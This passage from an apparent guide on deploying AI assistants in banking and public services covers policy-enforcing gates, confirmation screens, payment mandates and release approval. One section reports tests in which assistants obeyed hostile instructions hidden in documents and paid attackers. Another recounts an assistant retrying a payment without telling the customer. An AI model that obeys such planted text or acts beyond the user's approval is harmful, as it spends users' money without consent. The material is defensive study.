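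The check on each rule is essential. A shop's policy said to authenticate customers at the start of the conversation, and the language model wrote this as a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. That included the two tools that authenticate customers, so the assistant could never have authenticated anyone or used any other tool. Because of defects like this, the software repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. In a separate trial without these checks, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not function.

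Some bad rules pass the check. One telephone company required staff to confirm that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The system produced a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is when the company should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. An operator could test handwritten rules the same way before switching them on.

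They tested the finished rules with simulated airline and shop customers, and used a separate set of handwritten rules to count violations.

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed in a single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed in all of four attempts (pass^4) | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
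| Tasks completed without breaking policy | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline's assistant made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it, and the gate blocked 226 attempts. The assistant also completed more tasks, so violations did not fall simply because it did less. The gain in pass^4 is statistically significant, but the gain in success on single attempts is not. At the shop, the small falls in completed tasks could easily be due to chance.

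The violation rates without the gate depend partly on how strictly the policy is read. The main figures are based on a strict reading, in which every change needs a new confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes the assistant announced together, the rates without the gate are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The gate still cuts these to 2.6% and 5.3%, but the shop's gain in tasks completed without a violation nearly disappears.

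The stricter reading makes sense for payments. In one airline run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the assistant tried again without telling the customer. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer's approval covered only the first. A bank needs the same protection when a transfer times out, since the money may already have been sent. The bank should check the payment record before asking the customer to approve another attempt.

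NOMOS can't enforce rules about what the assistant says. A gate that examines only tool calls would not detect a missing notice, such as the required one about disputes in CXBench. A reviewing model like the one in Huyut's test can read the messages, so an operator may want both.

A gate also can't enforce a rule that the system failed to extract. At the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two policy clauses that the system never turned into rules, including one on where refunds may go. Other rules were too broad, such as a ban on changing basic economy flights that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy allows. People therefore have to check the finished rules against the policy for omissions as well as errors. Corners has published the gate's rules but not the software, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't repeat the experiment.

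### Other people's text and attempted fraud

An assistant that pays bills has to read text that its user didn't write, such as an invoice, a web page or a payee's message. The model receives this text alongside the user's request and can't reliably distinguish the two. If the assistant treated a sentence on a web page as an instruction, whoever wrote the page could spend the user's money. A public service has the same problem when a claimant uploads a letter. The letter may be evidence for the claim, but nothing in it should authorise a change to the claimant's bank details.

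The harness therefore has to track where each piece of text came from. Yu and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and documents containing hostile instructions. Without protection, the assistant did what the attacker wanted in 46.5% of 288 runs. Two defences that changed only the text the model received lowered this to 36.5% and 31.9%. When the gate allowed payments only to recipients the customer had named or who already appeared in the account's history, no attack succeeded.

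The gate let some unwanted payments through. In eight of the 288 runs, the assistant sent money that the customer hadn't asked it to send, and the rule allowed the payment because the recipient was in the account's history. The test bank had no written policy, so the researchers wrote one, and a bank's own manual might produce weaker rules.

The gate can also block honest customers' requests. With no attack under way, the assistant completed 70.8% of tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, but the test used only 16 different tasks, so the difference could be chance. The gate blocked payment of one bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. Ryt Bank's customers photograph bills to pay them, so the bank couldn't adopt this rule unchanged. It could show the account details and ask the customer to approve the new payee. In simulated workplace messaging, where people often want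 the assistant to act on what it reads, similar rules cut the share of tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%.

The person talking to the assistant may be a fraudster or may be acting under a fraudster's influence. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models on 107 attempted frauds at the same imaginary bank as τ-Banking. The models handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the cases safely. They did worst on the nine cases involving money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts, and no model handled more than two of those safely.

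In these runs, the search tool returned the relevant policy documents. When the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had to find them itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Pai and Xian call the results preliminary because each model tried each case only once and a language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, did all the grading. GPT-5.4 Nano also played the fraudsters. The test included no honest customers, so it can't show how many the assistants would have turned away.

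These figures are rough, but they are low enough that the bank should not rely on the assistant to detect fraud. The bank's existing fraud checks should apply to payments that the assistant drafts, and the assistant should have no tool for switching them off. Pai and Xian also point out that a request can look acceptable by itself but be unsafe because of something earlier in the conversation. The bank should therefore record events such as failed identity checks in its own systems, where ordinary code can act on them even if the customer starts a new chat.

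### Giving permission in advance

A customer can't confirm a purchase that an agent makes while they are asleep, so they have to set the limits beforehand. A mandate records those limits in a form that the shop and the payment companies can check. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a shared technical standard for mandates. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, according to the AP2 website.

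The AP2 protocol uses a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. Each starts as an open mandate containing the customer's limits and leads to a closed mandate for one purchase. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can cover the amount, the total budget, the merchants, the card or account, and whether the agent may use the mandate again. Earlier AP2 documents call the customer's conditions an Intent Mandate and the approval of a specific basket a Cart Mandate.

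Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes in size 8 for no more than £100, from either of two shops, by Friday. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how the purchase would work.

1. The agent writes the open mandates. They specify the shoes and the size, a maximum of £100, the two shops, the customer's debit card and an expiry time on Friday.
2. A screen that runs without a language model shows these limits to the customer, who approves and signs them. The signed mandates also identify the agent's digital key, so another agent can't use them.
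3. One shop offers the shoes for £92 plus £6 delivery, and signs a checkout for £98.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this checkout. They contain a code calculated from its contents, which would no longer match if anyone changed the items or the price.
5. The company that holds the customer's card details checks that the payment meets every limit, then releases a credential for making it.
6. The shop checks that the basket is the one it offered and that it fits the customer's limits. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout and takes the £98.
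7. The shop and the processor issue receipts.

The checks in steps 5 and 6 must run in ordinary code, even if the shop or the card company uses a language model elsewhere. If delivery had cost £12, the total of £104 would have failed, and the agent would have had to find another offer or ask the customer for a higher limit. But if the customer had mentioned a colour in the chat and the agent had left it out of the mandate, shoes in the wrong colour would have passed every check.

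A limit on each purchase doesn't cap total spending. An agent allowed to make repeated purchases of up to £100 could spend £1,000 on ten of them unless the mandate also sets a budget. Under AP2, an agent is also not supposed to present an open mandate again unless a verifier has rejected the previous attempt. But the limits exist because agents make mistakes, so the card company should keep its own list of used mandates rather than rely on the agent to follow this rule.

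The signed documents from this purchase would be evidence in a dispute.

| Document | Who signs it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The customer | Size 8 running shoes, up to £100, from either of two shops, by Friday |
| Checkout | The shop | These shoes for £98, including delivery |
| Closed mandates | The agent, or the customer when present to approve the purchase | Approval of this particular checkout |
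| Receipts | The payment processor signs the payment receipt, and the shop issues the checkout receipt | Whether they accepted the purchase |

Together, these documents can show that the customer agreed to spend up to £100 and that the shop charged what it had offered. They can't show that the agent understood the request, because the agent wrote the limits that the customer signed. AP2 also lets a shop or card company accept a signature from an approved agent provider in place of the customer's own. The provider's signature is weaker evidence if the customer's complaint is about the provider. AP2 doesn't cover how to decide a dispute or how long anyone must keep the documents.

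Visa's rules focus on the company that provides the agent. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 note from the law firm Goodwin, this company must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Much of the evidence in a dispute would therefore come from the provider's records. Goodwin advises providers to record what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, because a ticked box is not enough. Customers should also be able to narrow or withdraw their permission, and the change should take effect before the agent's next purchase.

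Even a complete record may not settle whether the customer authorised a purchase. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the customer's limits, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The customer could argue that they had obviously wanted a journey they could complete. To reduce disputes, Goodwin recommends asking for approval before riskier purchases, such as those with an unusual merchant or amount. This flight might have neither, so an agent that books travel should show the customer the itinerary before it pays.

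## Giving the user a real check

A user's review of an assistant's work depends on what an ordinary person can notice in a few seconds. Showing a customer an itinerary protects them only if they notice that a one-hour connection is too short to clear customs and recheck their bags. Ryt Bank relies on the customer's review to catch a transfer to the wrong John, and GOV.UK Chat asks users to check its answers against the linked guidance.

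### When a user can catch an error

Users can catch an error only if they have a reason to look, see the fact that reveals it, understand what it means, and can still stop the action.

| Condition | A transfer to the wrong John | A wrong answer about tax on a gifted house |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the fact | Yes, if the screen shows the full name and account | Only if they open guidance that states the rule |
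| Understands it | Yes, because they know which John they meant | Often not, because few people expect tax law to treat a gift as a sale |
| Has a reason to look | Yes, because their money is about to leave | No, because the answer is confident and welcome |
| Can still stop | Until they approve the transfer | Until they sign the house over |

The person giving away the house may have weeks to change their mind, but nothing prompts them to.

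People can check facts about themselves much better than they can check rules. If the answer about the heating payment had begun "If your pension is your only taxable income", a user who also received rent could have seen that the answer did not apply to them.

### How caseworkers used a chatbot's advice

The closest evidence on benefits comes from professional advisers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the American food benefit, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. One question was whether an elderly client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

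A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94, assigned at random, saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared these suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

The caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and 70% with the chatbot. To measure the effect of a single wrong suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions where at least some participants saw one.

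| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they lowered caseworkers' accuracy by 45 percentage points, while correct ones raised it by only ten. A chatbot therefore has to be right about 81% of the time on easy questions before caseworkers do better with it than without it, though this estimate is rough because there were only four such questions. Across all 35 questions, it has to be right only about 36% of the time, because most were hard and caseworkers were less accurate on them without help. A chatbot could therefore raise a team's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy on easy questions.

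Even when the chatbot was always right, the caseworkers answered only 65% of hard questions correctly, so they also rejected a lot of good advice. They could not tell which suggestions to trust, and their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Since trained staff could not judge the chatbot after 45 questions, a claimant who has asked only two is unlikely to be able to.

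Gosciak and colleagues studied caseworkers, partly because trained staff can stop a mistake before it reaches a client, so the trial does not measure how often the public would follow a wrong answer. Claimants usually know less about the rules, but they know their own circumstances, have more at stake than someone taking a test, and can look things up. Like the caseworkers, though, they would find it hard to spot a wrong answer about an unfamiliar rule, because it looks much like a right one.

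Some claimants also have little reason to question a wrong answer. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that about half of the people eligible for SNAP wrongly believe they are not. If an assistant wrongly told one of these people they were ineligible, it would confirm what they already believed.

Jo and colleagues interviewed ten SNAP applicants who had each been rejected at least once, and had them try an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and drew on an official policy manual. Participants expected people to speak more freely to an assistant than to a caseworker because they would feel less watched. Participants often preferred one or the other without clear evidence, so Jo and colleagues recommend telling applicants how well each performs. Ten interviews are too few to show how common misplaced trust is, but the caseworker trial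 supports the recommendation, because people who used the chatbot learned almost nothing about its accuracy. A claimant would learn more from an accuracy figure for benefits questions than from one for all subjects.

Reviewers do better in some tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who used an AI assistant to review default judgments, which are court rulings against people who did not respond to a claim. The reviewers caught most but not all of the assistant's wrong recommendations. One likely reason is that they checked each legal requirement separately, which gave them something definite to look for. An assistant could explain eligibility for a benefit the same way, by listing each condition and asking the claimant whether they meet it.

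### Understanding the answer

*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) reports two early pilots by FCA staff on whether language models help consumers understand financial products. In the first, staff asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain terms such as "annuity" in simple language. They gave more than 90% of the explanations at least four out of five for accuracy and the other criteria. The best responses lowered the reading level from that of a 14- to 16-year-old to about that of a 9- or 10-year-old. But a few of the readable explanations were inaccurate, and plain wording does not help a reader notice the errors.

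In the second pilot, participants chose a savings account on a simulated website. One group had a page of questions and answers, another had the page and a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. People with only the chatbot chose the right account less often than the other two groups, and adding the chatbot to the page did not help.

Participants could only pick from the chatbot's preset questions, and few of them used it much, so we can infer little from the result about assistants that answer questions users write in their own words. Yet even the participants who used the chatbot most were less likely to choose the right account than those with the page. Ahmed and colleagues think the way the chatbot presented information was at least partly responsible. A page shows all its questions at once, so readers can come across a condition they had not thought to ask about, while a chat shows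 only what they request. This is a good reason to keep the ordinary page easy to reach from the assistant.

People seem to use AI most for subjects where they are least able to check its answers. Consumer research published by the FCA found that 16% of consumers use AI to help with their personal finances, mainly to explain and compare things rather than to make decisions for them. Use was higher for complex matters such as investing, managing debt and planning for tax.

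### Warnings and source links

The web version of GOV.UK Chat opened with three messages about the technology and the risk of inaccurate answers. For the app, the Government Digital Service condensed these into one message to save space and added three introductory screens, the second of which encourages people to check answers against the sources.

The Government Digital Service has not published figures on how many people open the source links, or on whether those who read the warning catch more errors. A general warning is also hard to act on because it applies equally to the correct answer about bank interest and the wrong one about the gifted house. Users can't tell from it which answer to check.

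Evidence from web search suggests that few people open sources. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, when Google was placing AI-written summaries above some search results. When a page had a summary, people clicked a source link in it on 1% of visits, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. Many searches are trivial, and people may be more careful with a serious decision, such as giving away a house. An operator can find out whether they are by counting how often users open the links under answers to high-stakes requests.

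A source link can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who answered medical questions with and without a language model and judged whether its cited sources supported its answers. When they judged that a source supported the advice, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time and resisted wrong advice 35% of the time. Otherwise, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 92% of the time. Because the physicians judged the sources themselves, the comparison does not prove that the citations caused the difference, but it does show that even experts can read a source, find it supportive, and accept a wrong answer.

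Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the policy word for word, though they had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy. The assistant would also have to quote the relevant passage. In the case of the gifted house, quoting a passage about gifts between spouses would only make the wrong answer look better supported.

### Two screens for the same transfer

Users have a better chance of catching a mistake in a payment, provided the screen shows the right facts. Suppose a customer types "Send John 50 for dinner", and the assistant drafts a transfer of 500 ringgit to the wrong John. The bank could show either of these screens.

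| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Proceed? | Send 500 ringgit to John Tan? |
| Payee | John | John Tan, account ending 4471 |
| Amount | Not shown | 500 ringgit |
| Paid from | Not shown | Current account |
| Date | Not shown | Today |
| What differs from the request | Not shown | You wrote "50". You have never paid this account before |
| Choices | Yes or no | Send 500 ringgit, change, or cancel |

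On Screen A, the customer can't see either mistake. Screen B shows both and puts the amount on the button itself.

The assistant should not write the line about differences between the customer's request and the form, because a model that misread 50 as 500 may also report that they match. Ordinary code can compare the number the customer typed with the number in the form, but it can't do this for a request such as "the same as last time", so the screen should also show the customer's own words. The other details have to come from the draft that the payment software will execute.

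*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on office tasks. In one, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send them a file. The recipient and the file name look fine, but the file contains the raw invoices. A bank's customer faces the same problem when a payee's name is familiar but the account number came from a fraudster's email.

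Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
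| The same facts, with the combined effect of the steps stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Reorganising those facts may also have helped, but with only 20 people per screen, the adjusted difference could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a four-point worsening. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests.

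Real customers would probably catch fewer bad requests. Half of the requests in this test were bad, which gave participants good reason to look closely, but most drafts from a working assistant are correct. Careful checking also takes time. Ryt Bank's researchers put a conventional transfer at 30 to 45 seconds, so a half-minute check could use up all the time the assistant saved. A simple transfer has far fewer facts to read than a 12-step office task, which is a good reason to show only the facts that could reveal a mistake.

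Showing users more information can make some errors harder to spot. In an online experiment, the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) tested whether people could spot mistakes in credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Listing the data the algorithm had used made errors in that data harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty reasoning, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. Consumers welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm, as Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports. If a bank tests a screen only by asking customers whether they feel in control, it could therefore choose one that leads them to catch fewer errors.

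An operator can test the screen by putting deliberate mistakes in some of the drafts people review and counting how many they catch. Most of the drafts should be correct, as they would be in real use.

### When to ask

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a policy of asking the user to confirm everything. In the study, 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

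One group had to approve or deny each of the assistant's actions, and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. About a third let the assistant buy the lounge pass, and about a third let it read the transactions. They spent an average of eight seconds on each prompt. Some may have found the extra actions useful, since 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. But even if the call was useful, that didn't give the assistant permission to spend money.

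Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved 46% of those seven. A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, but when the prompts came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Perhaps they felt setting the rules had already dealt with the risk.

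Yan's simulation involved no real money, and some of the third group joined later without random assignment. It also lasted only a few minutes, too short to show what happens when prompts continue for months. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle computer files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem. Some users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. These reports can't show how common this is, but they show that people who tire of prompts may remove the check altogether.

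Users who see too many confirmation prompts check each one less carefully, because nearly all of them turn out not to matter. If one payment draft in 1,000 is wrong, a customer who makes one payment a week will see a wrong draft about once every 19 years, after approving hundreds of correct ones.

Suppose the bank can identify a riskier tenth of payments that contains half of the errors. If it asks only about those, one prompt in 200 will concern a real mistake, five times the rate if it asked about every payment. But the other half of the errors will go through without review. The bank can accept that only if those payments are small or easy to reverse, so that a customer who spots a mistake on their statement can still get the money back.

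*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about shopping agents. Whether an agent should buy without asking depends on the price, the urgency, whether the purchase can be reversed, and whether the user has given it good grounds to go ahead. Current models often went ahead when people would have wanted them to ask. Checking whether the user had given good grounds reduced this, with far fewer interruptions than confirming every purchase. People also differed on when an agent should ask, and a few of a person's past judgements predicted their view better than any choice of model or instructions.

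A bank could apply these findings like this.

| Payment | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| 20 ringgit to a regular payee | A short summary, with time to cancel |
| 500 ringgit to a regular payee who usually gets 50 | The full screen, with the unusual amount first |
| A first payment to one of two Johns | Both names and accounts, with neither already selected |
| A large payment to a new account | The full screen, followed by a delay |

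Asking the customer to choose between two payees named John probably works better than asking them to approve one, because they can't choose without looking. Ordinary code should decide which screen appears, so that a model's mistake about the payment can't also remove the check. The customer's preferences can add prompts, but should not remove prompts for large payments that are hard to reverse.

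A public service makes fewer requests of each user, so fatigue matters less. A claimant may file only one claim a year. The screen before the declaration should start with the answers that most affect the result, such as income and household members. Every certificate needs a check because it is hard to withdraw once issued.

### People who need another route

Even a well-designed confirmation screen fails some people. A blind customer hears the details in the order the screen reader announces them, so the payee and amount have to come before the button. The Government Digital Service checked that GOV.UK Chat's text box still works when people enlarge the text on their phones, and that screen readers can announce its character limit. A confirmation screen needs the same checks, especially for any warning shown only by colour.

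Someone who reads little English may understand "Proceed?" but not the line explaining what differs from the request. The operator should offer the confirmation screen in other languages and have people translate its fixed wording in advance. A model that translates the wording afresh each time could introduce a mistake into the check.

Distress can leave a person unable or unwilling to check what they are approving. A customer on the phone to a fraudster may approve every screen because the caller has told them to, and a clearer display of the amount won't help if they believe the payment will protect their savings. They need a delay and a member of staff to talk to. But the assistant may be easier for some people, such as the applicants Jo and colleagues interviewed who had felt criminalised by suspicious caseworkers. An operator should let people choose between the assistant and staff,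 and switch if they change their minds.

There is little evidence about people with limited digital skills. Jo and colleagues recruited their participants on Reddit and interviewed them by video call. Nine of the ten had a degree, and they rated their digital skills four out of five on average. People who struggle with apps may be unable to use an assistant's checks, so they need a telephone line or an office where staff can read out a draft, correct it or cancel it.

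That route has to work in practice. In Missouri, SNAP applicants must complete an interview, and most depend on a call centre for it. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports that callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of the state's refusals were made because applicants had not completed a step such as the interview, rather than because they were ineligible. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the failures violated the applicants' right to a fair procedure.

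People who gave up often called again, which made the queue longer for everyone. An assistant that refers its hardest questions to a line like this can make the wait worse. Operators should measure how many people get through and how long they wait, and count those who give up as people the service failed to help.

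## Approving release and retesting after changes

Before the public can use an assistant, someone who didn't build it should decide whether its limits, test results and confirmation screens are good enough. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers statistical models such as those behind lending decisions, calls this job "effective challenge". It takes expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get changes made. The approver therefore needs the power to postpone a launch.

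### What the approver needs

| Document | What it should contain | A reason to refuse release |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The requests the assistant may handle, and the tools and records it can reach | It has a tool that no permitted use needs |
| Test results | Errors by severity and subject, the number of runs, and the version tested | The team reports only an average, or tested an earlier version |
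| Known failures | Each type of error, with a decision to fix it, restrict the assistant or accept the risk | Nobody has made a decision about a severe error |
| Named owner | One person who answers for the assistant and can suspend it | The owner is a committee or the software supplier |
| Off switches | A separate switch for each function, and the result of the last drill | Staff can stop transfers only by shutting down the whole app |
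| Stopping conditions | The events or error rates that make staff use a switch | The condition is "significant harm", which nobody has defined |

Reviewing test results by severity often leads to partial approval. If an assistant passes 2,940 of 3,000 tests on disputed payments (98%), but in three of the 60 failures it prepared a dispute about the wrong payment, the bank could let it explain the dispute process and hold back the function that prepares disputes.

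Some errors, such as a payment the customer never approved, should stop a function the first time they happen. For more common errors, the limit has to allow for chance. If an assistant prepares 1,000 drafts a week and gets two wrong on average, it will get three or more wrong in about a third of all weeks, but six or more in only about one week in 60. Stopping the function at six errors in a week would therefore cause roughly one false alarm a year. The team should agree on the limit before launch, so that a bad week doesn't influence the choice.

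### What a reliability profile records

Every bank would write these documents differently, which makes it hard to compare assistants. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a standard form. Hsu once led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

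A profile makes a claim that tests can disprove, namely that a system works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary is

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the autonomy tier, from T0, where the system can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without anyone approving at the time. *O* is the setting, including the task, the customers, the country and the consequences of failure. *A*⁺ is the set of actions the system may take, and *A*⁻ is the set it may not. Both are chosen from twelve classes, ranging from reading records to moving money and creating other agents. *C* is the set of controls around the system, such as spending caps and logs.

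The profile adds evidence for the claim, an expiry date, a list of changes that would void it, and the signatures of those responsible. It also sets "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. A profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model with its harness, tools and permissions. This fits Huyut's evidence that the same model can follow rules better in one harness than in another.

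There are three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests the assistant in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. Each part of the boundary gets its own level, and the profile's headline level is the lowest of them:

*L* = min(*L*_T, *L*_O, *L*_A, *L*_C)

A bank therefore can't use thorough tests of its controls to disguise an untested claim about autonomy.

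The tests include ordinary tasks, requests just outside the permitted setting, broken tools, hostile instructions in documents and slow hand-overs to staff. Testers repeat the tasks and also test the people who approve the system's actions. At tier T2, a person must approve every material action. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the system as T3, whatever its settings. Testers can check for this by submitting deliberately incorrect proposals, which they block before any take effect.

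Much of this remains unproven. Hsu and colleagues have yet to compile profiles for real deployments and don't know whether two reviewers would classify the same system the same way, how many repeat runs are enough, or which measures predict real incidents. Their two worked examples require a system to recognise requests outside its boundary at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but don't specify that rate. Banks also have an incentive to classify their own systems favourably.

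The form leaves fairness, consumer law and cybersecurity to other frameworks. An assistant could therefore have a good profile and still omit a legal notice, as many did in CXBench, unless the bank makes the notice one of its floors.

### A profile for card disputes

This short profile is for an invented assistant that helps an American bank's customers dispute debit card payments.

| Field | Entry |
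|---|---|
| Claim | Reliable at tier T2 for disputed purchases on the bank's personal debit cards, within the limits below |
| Owner | The head of card disputes, by name |
| Version | The model, prompt, documents, tools and rules in force on the date of issue |
| Setting | Adult customers, logged in to the app and writing in English, who dispute one payment at a time |
| Permitted actions | Read the customer's own card payments, explain the process, draft a dispute, reply in the chat |
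| Prohibited actions | Submit a dispute, promise or pay a refund, contact the shop, read another customer's records |
| Controls | The customer approves the exact draft, and separate software submits it. Ordinary code works out deadlines. Staff decide on refunds |
| Floors | In 3,000 simulated conversations, no prohibited action, no submission without approval, no message that contradicts the action log, and no missing legal notice |
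| Known failure | Confuses two equal payments to the same shop on the same day. The screen now shows both and asks the customer to choose |
| Out of scope | Credit cards, business accounts, cash machines, stolen cards and suspected scams, which go to staff |
| Assurance | Level 2 for setting, actions and controls. Level 1 for autonomy. Headline level: 1 |
| Validity | One month, or until the next material change if that comes sooner |

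The floor on legal notices is probably the hardest to meet, given CXBench's banking results. The bank could have ordinary software display the notice on the confirmation screen instead of relying on the model.

Hsu and colleagues classify notifying a customer as "external communication", which they rate as hard to reverse. Both of their examples are tools for staff, which can work without external communication. An assistant that talks to customers needs it, so its profile has to permit replies in the chat while prohibiting messages to anyone else.

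The headline level is 1 because, before launch, the bank has no logs of real customers approving drafts and can only assert that customers will read what they approve. According to Hsu and colleagues, even an independent assessor needs approval logs from the actual deployment to check a claim about autonomy. A bank can get those logs only by releasing the assistant to some customers, which is a good reason to start with only a few.

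### Releasing in stages

After web and app pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service released it without publicity to all GOV.UK app users to see how people used it in real conditions and whether the safety measures worked.

Each stage could reveal an error only if it occurred and someone noticed it. This table shows the chances of this for an error that affects one answer in 1,000, assuming reviewers read a random sample.

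| Stage | Questions asked | Chance that the error occurs | Answers reviewed | Chance that a reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pilot | 23,838 | Almost 100% | 1,084 | 66% |
| App pilot | 2,670 | 93% | 1,338 | 74% |
| Release without publicity | More than 15,000 | Almost 100% | Not reported | Unknown |

A reviewer was slightly less likely to see this error in the web pilot than in the app pilot, even though the web pilot had nearly nine times as many questions. More users give the operator more evidence only if the operator also reads more answers.

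The Government Digital Service said careful testing had given it the confidence to release the assistant more widely, but it did not give a score that the assistant had to reach at each stage. An operator that sets a required score in advance will find it harder to go ahead after a disappointing pilot.

Several people commenting on the launch announcement asked whether the assistant would come to the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service replied that it plans to "explore" this, partly for people without a smartphone, but gave no date. A website version would need its own pilot, because neither earlier pilot had a typical sample of the public.

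A bank can add a "shadow mode" stage, in which the card-dispute assistant drafts disputes that nobody submits and staff compare them with the ones they prepared themselves. The bank could next offer the assistant to employees who have accounts, and then to 1% of customers for disputed payments under $50. Every stage needs a limit on the possible loss and a quick way to return to the previous stage.

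The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, has asked how its examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe ones, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Written limits for each stage of a trial would be good evidence that it is controlled.

### When to test again

Test results apply only to the version tested, so the operator should decide in advance which changes require a retest and how much of the test to repeat.

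| Change | A possible new error | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The assistant gives a legal notice after the customer approves instead of before | Everything |
| New prompt | An instruction to be brief removes conditions from answers | All difficult cases and a sample of ordinary ones |
| New documents | A page on inheritance tax now ranks above the one on capital gains tax | Questions on both subjects |
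| New or changed tool | The transfer tool starts to accept foreign currencies, and the assistant picks the wrong one | Every task that uses the tool, including failures and timeouts |
| New rule | The code allows 30 days to cancel, but the help text still says 14 | Dates on both sides of the limit, and answers that mention it |
| New users or uses | Business customers ask about rules that the tests never covered | A new set of questions, then a small pilot |

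An overall score can hide new errors caused by a change. Suppose an assistant answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly before an update and 905 afterwards. The update may have corrected 35 answers and made 30 previously correct ones wrong. The team should read those 30 first, because one of them could be a severe error in a subject the approver had considered safe.

Official guidance changes too often for a full test after every edit. An operator can link each test question to the pages its answer depends on, so that editing a page triggers only the questions linked to it. The operator also needs to run full tests regularly, because a new page can displace an old one in the search results without triggering the old page's questions.

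Suppliers can change an assistant too. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a supplier may switch the underlying model under an existing contract. The firm recommends a contract term that requires notice of material changes. The bank can also run a small, fixed set of questions every day to detect unannounced changes.

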